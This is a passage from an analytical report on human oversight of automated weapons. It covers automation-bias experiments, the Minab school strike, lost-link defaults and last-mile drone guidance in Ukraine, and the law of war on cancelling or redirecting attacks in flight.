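The comparison is good evidence that two organisations can use similar machines very differently, but weaker evidence that the Navy's way is safer. Patriot crews had to be ready for ballistic missiles, which left them less time for discussion. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes also shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people, while the ship was fighting Iranian vessels. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a military one descending towards them. The 1991 manual came out after the shootdown, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned.

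Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita present the Vincennes shootdown as a case of people failing to trust a machine that was right. Cummings puts more of the blame on the display, which did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing. During the battle, sailors had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the rate in their heads or on paper. On Cummings's account, the crew may have misread the machine rather than distrusted it.

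The Navy relies on several sailors to check each other, but Cummings points to research showing that people feel less responsible for a task when they share it, and suggests that they may come to rely on the computer as another member of the group. In a flight simulation that Cummings describes, participants who had to justify their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Having several people check may therefore help only if each has to answer for a particular check.

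### Do people rely more on software when they are in a hurry?

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested this with a simulated Tomahawk strike in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. Before launch, participants had to match missiles on several ships to planned missions, either by hand or by asking the software for a set of matches. The software's plans always obeyed the fixed rules, such as giving each mission the right type of warhead, but they were usually not the best available.

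The study analysed results from 16 people, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one session, each had a comfortable five minutes to plan. In the other, new orders reversed the priorities of the missions after three and a half minutes, leaving a minute and a half to plan again. The odds of using the software doubled under time pressure (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Neither people's scores nor the sequences of steps they used to solve the problem changed significantly.

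With 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a real change in strategy. It also measured how much people relied on the software, not whether they relied on it too much. The best score in the hurried session came from someone who accepted the software's plan as good enough and then improved one part of it. Others refused to use the software because they thought they could do better by hand, and they seemed to suffer most when the orders changed. The software never offered a forbidden match, so nobody could make the deadliest kind of mistake.

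### What happens when the advice is wrong

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, directly tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to wrong advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Most then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew more.

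Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age from the earlier study who had been to university. Using a statistical model, they estimated that on the easier images, where anyone could check the aircraft's features, the chance of switching to the AI's wrong answer was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

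Military training might explain the gap between cadets and civilians, which would be encouraging, since Parasuraman and Manzey had found that training did not prevent automation bias. But cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice against 52 per cent for civilians, who were close to chance. The model adjusts for this, but it cannot separate the effect of training from other differences between the groups. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of what the average member of the US military receives.

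Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that distrust of algorithms is far more common than overtrust. That figure is probably inflated. It is based on 516 cadet trials, about as many as the design would yield for all the easier images with AI advice. That total would include trials where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and cadets who kept their answer in those trials did not reject the advice.

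Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as extensively tested. The study treats this as well-placed trust, but in the experiment that description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. Good test results could similarly mislead an operator in a district full of civilian trucks.

People deferred to the machine much more often than the cadets did in two experiments on deciding whom to kill. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to tell enemy fighters from civilians in images that left them unsure. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and when it disagreed, participants reversed their identification most of the time. One likely reason is that they had no good way to check, whereas the cadets could look at the wings again. An operator with a blurred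 seeker image and a confidence score may be closer to Holbrook's participants than to the cadets.

### Soldiers who distrust the software

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) found the opposite of automation bias. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might be harmed. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that giving participants more detail about the information removed the difference.

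Other research also shows people being wary of machine advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser understood morality, and none said they had followed it blindly. The Australian Army Research Centre reports simulations of lethal decisions in which people may have given an AI tool's data no weight.

These results count against the idea that soldiers will rubber-stamp whatever a computer suggests. They provide less evidence about whether soldiers catch mistakes. The Israeli experiments compared trust in software with trust in an intelligence officer, and a person can be more sceptical of the software yet fail to notice errors by either. People who say they think for themselves may also be poor judges of what influenced them.

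Operators may also behave differently in war. *Black Box Warfare* cites reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved suggestions from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, whoever set that level made the important choice, and an experiment on individual operators would not detect it.

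All these tests also involve advice that a person accepts or rejects. A supervisor under veto control has to notice that something is wrong when the software has raised no alarm, and an operator watching a missile fly towards the wrong ship is likely to face this task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that their design could not measure errors of omission, which is a serious gap.

### Errors in the target list

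A missile can accurately hit a target that should never have been on the list. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two US Tomahawks hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The newspaper spoke to officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The Pentagon has not released its report, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

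The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images showed that by 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance. Reuters' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* reported in March that officials preparing the target appeared to have used old intelligence. Officials who later spoke to the Los Angeles Times confirmed this and also blamed hurried planning, cuts to civilian-protection staff, and overreliance on AI.

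Accounts of the AI's role have changed. In March, officials thought human error was the most likely cause, according to *'Targeting Error, Outdated Data'*, ABP Live's summary of a New York Times report. Both accounts could be true if people relied on a tool that passed on an old record, but that will be hard to judge until the Pentagon publishes its findings.

An analyst had recorded that the site now seemed to include a school, but the note sat in a separate intelligence tool, not in the database behind the strike list, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, which relays a CNN investigation. The targeting systems also flagged some Iranian records as out of date. CNN's sources said that senior commanders approved some of the flagged strikes anyway, two of them citing "expediency". If so, automation bias does not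 explain that part of the failure, because people overruled the systems' warnings.

An override in flight could hardly have saved the school, because the missiles were presumably on course for their assigned building. An onboard camera might have shown a building where the list placed one, so someone would have needed new information to recognize the mistake. The analyst's note had been available before launch, when there was more time to act on it.

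Even before launch, there was little time to check targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Rechecking each one for half an hour would have taken more than 500 hours of work, which a large staff could manage but a few people in a rush could not. Shereshevsky expects software to add to this burden. In one illustration, a human-led process finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day. Unless more people do the checking, each target gets less scrutiny, and checkers are more likely to miss an outdated record.

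### Would people do better without the machine?

Supervisors miss machine errors, but people working alone also choose wrong targets, so removing the machine would not necessarily save lives. Hawley, despite his criticism of Patriot, thinks a high degree of automation is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators trying to control every shot would be overwhelmed.

A supervisor can also increase the total number of mistakes. Suppose software recommends 1,000 attacks, 50 of them wrong, and the supervisor stops half of the wrong ones but also rejects 4 per cent of the right ones. That leaves 25 wrong attacks and 38 missed opportunities, or 63 mistakes instead of 50. Most people would still prefer this result if the wrong attacks kill civilians and the missed ones can wait. A ship's crew under fire might not, since one rejected interception could sink the ship.

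To find out whether supervision helps, researchers would need to give the same cases to people alone, software alone and people supervising the software, and count wrong attacks separately from wrong refusals. Some errors should come with no alert, and some should be in the target list, where the supervisor cannot detect them without outside information. The participants should be working crews who share the job as they would in combat, with realistic time limits.

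In a realistic test, the machine's errors would also need to be rare. In the cadet experiment the advice was wrong about half the time, which no military would accept from a real system. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review finding that people make more automation-bias errors with aids that are consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. A supervisor who has seen 500 correct identifications may therefore be worse at catching the next mistake than any of these participants. A test long enough to show this would be expensive.

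The Army's operational tests of new Patriot software come somewhat closer to such conditions. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still happened in these tests, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced a situation they had not trained for.

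## What happens when the link is lost?

When a weapon stops receiving signals from its operator, its software often cannot tell whether the enemy is jamming the link, a hill is blocking it or the operator is busy with something else. People therefore have to decide before launch what the weapon will do if it receives no signal. This choice, the weapon's *lost-link default*, determines whether an attack goes ahead once nobody can stop it.

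### Five possible defaults

| Default | What it costs the attacker | What it risks for bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on to the selected target | Little, unless the target has moved or lost its importance | Nobody can stop the attack if civilians arrive or the weapon follows the wrong object |
| Wait for the link to return | Time, fuel and more exposure to air defences | Little at first; later it depends on what the weapon does when fuel runs low |
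| Go home or to a place chosen earlier | The attack, though the weapon may survive | An armed weapon flies to a place that nobody may have checked recently |
| Disarm, self-destruct or come down | The attack and usually the weapon | Falling wreckage, and perhaps explosives left on the ground |
| Search for a target | Little, though the weapon may attack a decoy or its own side | The weapon may attack someone whom no person selected |

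A weapon that waits for the link to return needs a second default for when it runs low on fuel. Returning home suits a drone that drops bombs and can fly again, but not most missiles, because they cannot land.

Ending the attack whenever the link is lost could be a reasonable default on a city street but a very wasteful one at the front. Suppose, with invented figures, that a brigade at the front sends 100 drones against military vehicles, and jamming cuts the link to 60 of them after the pilots have marked their targets. In three of those 60 cases, something then happens that would make a pilot call off the attack, such as a civilian car pulling up alongside. If the drones end the attack by default, the brigade gives up 57 sound attacks to prevent three bad ones, or 19 for each. On a city street, 20 of the 60 attacks might be bad, and the brigade would give up only two sound attacks to prevent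 each one.

Someone also has to decide how long a silence must last before it counts as a lost link, since signals often fade for a moment and come back. A missile that waits ten seconds may hit something before it reacts, while one that reacts after one second could end an attack because of a brief fade.

In the shipping lane, the link might fail just after the operator has sent the position of the second warship. The operator would not know whether the missile had received the order. Carrying on would take the missile to open water if it had received the order, but to the frigate beside the ferry if it had not.

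### The American rule of 2012

The first edition of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in November 2012, included a rule about lost links. It covered semi-autonomous weapons "onboard or integrated with unmanned platforms", such as a missile carried by a remotely piloted aircraft. If communications failed or deteriorated, such a weapon was not to select and attack any target, or specific group of targets, that an authorised operator had not already selected.

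The rule prohibited searching for new targets but allowed the original attack to continue. A drone that had lost its link could still fly into the truck its pilot had marked, even if a school bus had since stopped beside the truck. The rule required that a person had selected the target, but not that anyone confirm the selection still made sense.

The directive's lost-link rule for unmanned platforms probably did not cover a missile fired from a crewed ship, because the directive listed munitions separately from platforms and the ship is a crewed platform. A drone that carries its warhead into the target is harder to classify, because it is both an unmanned aircraft and a munition.

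This gap was narrower than it looks, because a missile designed to search for new targets after losing its link would have counted as an autonomous weapon, whatever had launched it. Unless it fell under one of the directive's exceptions, such as close defence against incoming attacks, three senior Pentagon officials would have had to approve it before development and again before troops received it. A drone that did not meet the lost-link rule could be approved in the same way.

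### What the 2023 edition changed

The Department of Defense dropped the sentence about lost communications when it reissued the directive in January 2023. The new edition has a similar effect because it exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if the weapon has no mode in which it is intended to work as an autonomous weapon. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, takes this to mean that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs a review. A drone that began choosing targets when its link failed would have such a mode. So would a missile from a crewed ship that did the same, which makes the new test broader than the old rule.

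The 2023 test is also weaker in one respect, because it depends on what designers intend a weapon to do, whereas the 2012 rule specified what a weapon must not do when communications failed. If a drone loses its link, then loses sight of the marked truck and locks onto a tractor instead, it still counts as semi-autonomous because nobody intended that.

The new edition of the directive treats a lost link as a failure, a term that covers poor communications, jamming and software errors. Designers must reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which the directive says does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. Tests and training once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, but now they must provide "sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement.

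The directive's limits on time and area become stricter without a link, because a weapon that cannot stay within them must stop if it can't get further input from an operator. But a drone 300 metres from the truck its pilot marked is normally well inside both limits, so it can continue the attack.

Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, called the revision "not a major policy change" and said the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). That seems a fair description of how both editions treat lost links.

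### How jamming led to last-mile guidance

The war in Ukraine has tested these defaults. Pilots there fly small attack drones by video from an onboard camera, so they need one signal to see and another to steer. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how both armies jam those signals, often close to the vehicles and positions they most want to protect. A pilot could fly a drone several kilometres, find a tank and then lose the drone in the last few hundred metres.

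Links also fail without enemy interference. Hills and buildings can block the signal as a drone descends, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces has acknowledged that the country's own jamming frequently disrupts its drones. The Hornet, an attack drone that communicates through Starlink satellites, can lose its connection in a steep dive, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. Even a working link may be too slow. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds, which make a moving vehicle hard to hit.

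Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator quoted by El HuffPost, says pilots often lose the signal shortly before impact. Drone makers responded with last-mile guidance, which continues the attack if the link fails after the pilot has marked a target. Ukraine says some drones in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, reached their targets this way after losing contact.

### How much more often do the drones hit?

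CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, so units that had needed eight or nine drones for one target could often manage with one or two.

These figures come from interviews with officers and manufacturers, not from a trial. Several interviewees agreed on them, but some of these people sell the technology. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reports a similar figure from Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules. He said preliminary results from one brigade showed a rise from 20 to 80 per cent. His figure adds little independent support because CSIS interviewed him too.

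The improvement also depends on the pilot. Interviewees told CSIS that highly skilled pilots hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time without the software. For the best of them, reaching 70 to 80 per cent would raise the hit rate by about half, not quadruple it. A hit here means reaching the tank or trench, not necessarily a weak point where a strike would destroy it. Still, the reported gain is so large that last-mile guidance would probably be worth having even if the interviewees had exaggerated it by half.

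In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. The ministry did not give the starting number. The increase also doesn't show whether the hit rate rose, because launching ten times as many guided drones with the same software would produce about ten times as many successful strikes.

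The ministry and Brave1, the state's defence innovation cluster, had just tested guidance modules from seven companies against moving vehicles. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed. The result is encouraging, but each product's reliability remains quite uncertain, because a module that hit only half the time would still have an even chance of passing.

The technology has spread quickly. CSIS reports that in 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a per cent of the nearly two million it acquired that year. By September 2026 Ukrainian forces were using more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems to strike targets, according to the ministry. More than 200 companies in the country were making AI drones, and troops could choose from 46 AI products on a state marketplace, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення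 дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026).

### The pilot's last chance to abort

Before last-mile guidance, a drone that lost its link usually missed or crashed, so jamming generally ended the attack. Nobody had designed this as a safety measure, and a drone full of explosives could still come down on someone. With last-mile guidance, a jammed drone continues its attack, and the pilot can no longer abort it.

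This can endanger people near the target. If an army puts a jammer beside an ammunition truck in a village, the jammer may no longer save the truck, but it can stop a pilot from steering the weapon away after seeing a child run into the road.

While the link survives, a pilot may keep some control. CSIS describes one widely used system, the VGI-9, that lets the pilot make small adjustments after the software takes over, for example to hit a thinner part of a tank's armour. CSIS also writes that Ukrainian operators can override autonomous functions, but does not say whether a VGI-9 pilot can cancel a lock or turn the drone away completely.

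Only hits counted under the published criteria for the September test, so a manufacturer could pass without showing that a pilot could call off an attack. The ministry says that a human still decides whether to strike. That is true of these drones, but the human decides before the software takes over.

Better software lengthens the time between that decision and impact. At 28 metres a second, the speed in the earlier worked example, a drone that locks on at 500 metres flies for 18 seconds before it hits. CSIS reports that recognition software can lock on at an average of one kilometre in combat and up to two in good conditions. Flying those distances would take 36 and 71 seconds. Locking on from farther away helps a drone get through jamming, but it also gives people more time to walk into the target area.

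In a trial described by the Kyiv Independent, the gap was far longer. A reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car from several angles and passed the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which flew off to find it. Rain blurred the attack drone's camera, and the drone flew off course for about 20 minutes. The operators left the controls alone, and it eventually corrected itself and found the car. If the link had failed in war, they could not have corrected its course themselves. The method could let people select a target 100 kilometres away, about an hour's flight at the same 28 metres a second.

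### When the drone searches for itself

If the pilot loses the link before marking a target, the drone has no marked target to continue towards. It can land, return home or search. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described an operator guiding a drone to the target area, where it searches by itself if contact fails. The expert warned that an error during a long flight, perhaps 200 kilometres, could make such a drone a danger to civilians or friendly troops.

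The 2012 American rule barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from attacking after it lost its link unless a person had already selected the particular target. Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, according to CSIS, which makes it harder to say when one of its drones counts as one.

It is hard to say what a lost link means for the Hornet drone, because descriptions of its use differ. El HuffPost says an operator identifies and marks the target, and software takes over if the link drops. But Nick Brown, an analyst at the defence publisher Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets as they found them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Both descriptions may be accurate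 if crews use the drone in different ways. If an operator has already marked the target, losing the link leaves that choice in place, but if the drone was sent to find targets in a rough area, a person may never have chosen an individual target.

In an interview with the Kyiv Independent in late 2025, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that the software on Ukrainian drones could tell a tank from a person but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. After losing its link, a drone with this software can still follow a soldier whom the pilot has marked, but if it has to find a soldier on its own, it could kill a Ukrainian soldier or a civilian.

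### A link that jamming cannot cut

Some drones avoid the problem by trailing an optical fibre back to the pilot. Russia began using them in large numbers in 2024, and Ukraine followed. The fibre carries the video and the pilot's commands, so neither radio jamming nor hills can interrupt them. The pilot can usually see the target clearly until impact and can still turn the drone away in the last seconds.

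A drone controlled through an optical fibre can fly only as far as the fibre reaches, commonly 10 to 20 kilometres, although some spools are longer. The spool's weight reduces the explosives or batteries the drone can carry. The fibre can catch on trees and buildings or break when the drone turns sharply. A trailing fibre is also impractical for a missile that flies hundreds of kilometres at high speed.

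A pilot must also steer each drone until impact, unless software takes over the last part of the attack. OSW (2025), a Warsaw think tank, writes that Ukraine's leaders see drones as a possible answer to their shortage of soldiers. Such software eases the shortage more than a fibre does, because it frees the pilot sooner for the next drone.

If its fibre breaks, a drone without guidance software will probably crash, while one with last-mile guidance can carry on, much like a torpedo whose wire has broken. American policy barely covers drones without guidance software. Both editions of the Pentagon's directive exclude munitions that an operator guides manually, and they give wire-guided munitions as an example.

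### The security cost of an abort channel

An enemy may block an operator's order to stop a weapon, or try to send a false order over the same channel. Militaries therefore tend to judge an abort command partly as a safety feature and partly as a weakness.

The Pentagon's directive reflects both concerns. The 2012 edition required weapons to be robust against failures that could let unauthorised parties take control. The 2023 edition requires protection against tampering and cyberattack, and adopts the department's ethical principles for AI, under which people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 likewise calls for military AI that is controllable and protected from unauthorised interference, according to Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*. These aims are compatible, but any means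 of control that designers add to a weapon must also be protected.

Encrypting the link means crews have to load the right keys before a mission, which has caused trouble with the StormBreaker bomb. A weapon that sends pictures back may also reveal its position by transmitting. If a missile depends on surprise, commanders may prefer that it not transmit, even if that gives them a poorer view of the target.

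A false retargeting order could do more damage than a false abort. A false abort wastes a weapon, or perhaps a whole salvo if every missile has the same flaw, but a false retargeting order could send a warhead into a hospital or back towards the ship that fired it. A military might therefore be more willing to accept a channel that can only abort than one that can also retarget. With an abort-only channel, the operator in the shipping lane could save the ferry but could not send the missile to the second warship.

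Deciding what a weapon should do when it loses the link may be a harder problem than false orders, because an enemy can jam the link without breaking any encryption. If a missile ends its attack whenever it loses the link, anyone who can jam the link can stop the missile. An army that adopted this default for all its drones in Ukraine would lose much of the protection against jamming that last-mile guidance provides. Militaries can therefore accept an abort command more easily than a rule that weapons must abort when they lose the link.

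Militaries have sometimes accepted a rule that a weapon must not attack after losing its link, when a mistake would have been bad enough. The nuclear-armed Mark 45 torpedo, for example, could not explode once its wire broke. With a small drone, commanders usually let the attack continue. An anti-ship missile in a crowded shipping lane falls between these cases. A navy could reasonably set it to carry on over open water but come down in the sea if it lost the link near merchant ships.

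## What does the law of war require once the weapon is in flight?

An attacker's legal duties continue after launch. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once they learn that the target is civilian or has special protection, as a hospital does. They must do the same if they learn that the attack would cause excessive harm to civilians.

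This duty to cancel builds on three principles. *Distinction* allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm its planners expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. *Precautions* are practical steps to protect civilians, such as verifying the target and choosing a less dangerous weapon or time of day.

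If the operator in the shipping lane learns that the missile is following a civilian tanker, the principle of distinction requires the operator to abort the attack. The decision is harder with the ferry, because the frigate beside it is still a lawful target and the commander has to weigh the passengers likely to die against the value of sinking the warship. The treaty has no formula for this, and two reasonable commanders might decide differently.

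### Which states have accepted the duty

In *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare* (2014), Sassòli and Quintin counted 173 states party to the treaty. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Iran were not among them. So when the United States fires a Tomahawk at Iran, the duty to cancel can bind it only as customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding.

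Most states and most experts think the duty is part of customary law. In Just Security, the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Matthew King call the American position on Article 57 as a whole "somewhat unclear", but they do not say the same of this duty. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual tells forces to take feasible precautions, such as cancelling or suspending an attack based on new information. The US Air Force copied the wording of Article 57(2)(b) into a legal pamphlet in 1976, before states adopted the treaty.

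The treaty is less clear about ships. Its rules on protecting civilians cover attacks from the sea or air against targets on land, but do not otherwise change the law of war at sea, and lawyers disagree about how far they apply. The San Remo Manual of 1995, a non-binding restatement by lawyers and naval experts, includes the same duty to abort for attacks at sea. A navy that denied any duty to abort an attack on a tanker would have little support, but the treaty alone might not be enough to prove it wrong.

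### Does an abort command create a duty to watch?

Anyone who knows that an attack is unlawful and can stop it must do so, whatever their rank, according to Sassòli and Quintin. A duty to look for signs of a mistake is less obvious. Sassòli and Quintin read Article 57(2)(b) as covering only what an attacker actually becomes aware of. Carelessness falls under the separate duty to verify targets.

According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), commanders must gather and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. The ICRC considers instructions issued beforehand insufficient because the duty to cancel continues during the attack. If verification ended at launch, an army could escape that duty by switching off its operators' screens.

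"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. A drone crew with live video and one missile in the air can easily keep watching the target, so they probably have to. A controller with dozens of Tomahawks on two-hour flights cannot watch every target the whole time, but can read a warning that one of them is a school. Sassòli and Quintin accept that, for long-range missiles, the duty depends partly on whether the design allows an abort or a diversion. They note that surveillance drones raise the standard of information that others can expect from an attacker.

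An army that installs a datalink may therefore have a legal duty to have someone watch the attack and act. An army without one still has its other duties. Blank (2025), in *The Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that losing technical capabilities does not change the core obligations. If a commander expects jamming to cut the link halfway through the flight, the sensible reading is that the checks before launch must be good enough for an attack that nobody can stop.

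### Is a redirected missile a new attack?

The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 27*, a legal exercise on the website of NATO's cyber defence centre, describes a hypothetical war between State A and State B. State A launches four missiles, and someone interferes with each of them in flight.

| Missile | What happens in flight | Where it lands | The Toolkit's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A learns that the target is a home with civilians inside, and diverts the missile | An empty car park | A cancels one attack and begins another, on a civilian object |
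| 2 | B expects the strike to kill its civilians, takes control of the missile and sends it back | A civilian neighbourhood in A | B unlawfully attacks civilians |
| 3 | A and B struggle for control, and investigators cannot tell who had it at the end | A neighbourhood in B | A's launch is an attack; B's interference is not, but may break other rules |
| 4 | A has aimed at a civilian neighbourhood by mistake; B, unaware of this, shifts the missile slightly so that it can accuse A of a war crime | The same neighbourhood | A may have failed to verify its target; B violates its own people's right to life |

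The law of war treats everything that is not a military objective as a civilian object, and forbids attacks on civilian objects even when they are empty. If diverting the weapon into the car park counts as a new attack, an operator who does so to save the family in the house seems to break the law.

Schmitt and King avoid this by treating the diversion as a continuation of the original attack, since the aircraft, weapon and crew are the same. Otherwise, they argue, sparing civilians could be a war crime. Adil Haque replied in Just Security's *The “Shift Cold” Military Tactic* that this reasoning would also cover plainly illegal attacks. If an operator launches at a lawful target, then steers the missile towards a beloved cultural leader to demoralise the enemy's population, the attack is illegal even though the aircraft, weapon and crew are still the same.

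Haque prefers to call the diversion a cancellation. The treaty defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and an operator who diverts a missile only to spare civilians is not acting against the adversary. Haque compares the operator to the pilot of a crippled fighter who steers for the emptiest ground within reach. The operator must still choose a place where the missile will do as little harm as possible.

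The Cyber Law Toolkit objects that this makes the legal label depend on the operator's motive. It treats the diversion as both a cancellation and a new attack, and accepts that State A then has two conflicting duties. It suggests that lawyers could resolve the conflict by allowing State A a defence or by narrowing the definition of civilian objects. This may be the tidiest reading of "attack", but it would be very hard to teach to a crew with thirty seconds to act, whereas Haque's version gives them a rule they can use. None of these lawyers thinks the crew should let the missile hit the house.

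The disagreement matters much less when a controller retargets a missile against something of military value. Haque points out that distinction and proportionality apply to the final target whether one calls the attack new or continuing. The commander who switches the missile from the frigate to the second warship therefore needs to verify that ship and consider who is near it. The commander may have only minutes, which makes fewer precautions feasible than a day of planning would. But having little time is also a reason not to retarget, particularly if the operator could ditch the missile in the sea instead.

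Crews may also divert a weapon to save their own troops, and civilians may be near the new point of impact. Schmitt and King would apply proportionality, counting the troops' survival as the military advantage. They give that survival considerable weight, so a crew would not simply compare the number of soldiers saved with the number of civilians killed.

### When the enemy redirects it

The treaty requires State B to protect its own civilians from attacks only as far as feasible. As van Benthem argues in *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021), lawyers can avoid a clash of duties by how they interpret "feasible". On the Toolkit's reading, a measure that breaks another rule, such as the ban on attacking civilians, is not feasible. The duty to protect would then not justify sending the second missile back if that meant attacking civilians. State B could still lawfully send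 it into an empty field, if it could find one.

State B interferes with the third missile over its own territory, so the interference is not violence "against the adversary" and the rules on attacks do not apply. State B must still take constant care to spare civilians, and human rights law protects their right to life. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, State B violated that right if people died, because it interfered without being sure that it could control the missile.

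State A might share the blame for leaving its missile open to interference. The Cyber Law Toolkit suggests that feasible precautions could include protecting a weapon's control system, although it says no state has explicitly accepted this. If states did, they would have a legal duty, as well as a military reason, to secure the channel that carries an abort command.

In the case of the fourth missile, State A relied on bad intelligence when it had the means to identify the target properly, as the United States may have done at Minab. Yet on one reading of the law, State A does not breach its duty of precaution, because State B's interference, not State A's mistake, caused the deaths. This seems too generous to State A, because its failure to check was just as bad before State B interfered with the missile.

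### When only the seeker has the information

A missile's computer may hold data showing that the missile is following a tanker while nobody at the battery knows. The negotiating history suggests that an error has to be apparent to a person. Sassòli and Quintin report that Brazil proposed replacing "if it becomes apparent" with "if they perceive", and later explained that it understood "apparent" to mean becoming aware or realising. The ICRC likewise holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgment to a machine.

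Data that never leaves the missile therefore cannot trigger the duty to cancel. If the missile sends the data to a screen and the operator misses it, the error may still not have been apparent to anyone, but the attacker may have failed to take feasible care. The dispute over the Patriot crew that did not abort its interceptor showed how hard such cases are to judge afterwards.

The person who knows that an attack is unlawful may also lack the authority to stop it. Switzerland once declared that the precautions in Article 57(2) bound only commanders at battalion level or above, but withdrew the declaration in 2005. Britain applies the duty to cancel an attack to people who have both the authority and the practical possibility to stop it. Sassòli and Quintin accept the practical condition, but object to exempting someone because of rank if that person knows the attack is unlawful and can stop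 it.

Under the American manual, as Schmitt and King quote it, subordinates generally may not cancel an attack just because they would have weighed civilian harm differently from their commander. But if new information shows a risk to civilians, they must report it promptly or, in appropriate circumstances, cancel the attack. They should normally have authority to cancel, especially when the commander cannot follow events. In the shipping lane, the aircraft's crew would have to report the ferry, and the operator at the battery could abort without permission if there was no time to ask for it.

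If no one can learn what the seeker has found, the legal judgement has to be made before launch. For autonomous weapons, the ICRC says that users must ensure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. Its analysis excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigation or in locking on to a pre-defined target, so it may not cover the missile in the shipping lane. But the missile's commander has a similar problem, because someone who knows that the seeker confuses tankers with frigates, and that the lane is full of tankers, can foresee the mistake before launch.

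### Must armies buy weapons that can be stopped?

Attackers have to take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons. The ICRC argues that this may sometimes require them to use a weapon that a person can stop over an autonomous one that is too fast for anyone to intervene, if that would reduce civilian harm. It adds that an army cannot excuse a missing precaution by pointing to the weapon it chose, if another weapon would have made that precaution feasible. On this view, autonomous weapons need to be designed so that users can monitor them and deactivate them in time or, failing that, need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise themselves.

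This reading of the law has some precedent. NATO's secretary-general reportedly said in 1999 that international law requires the use of precise weapons. Sassòli and Quintin criticise the use of cluster bombs in populated areas during the 2003 Iraq war because they found no explanation of why other weapons would not have worked.

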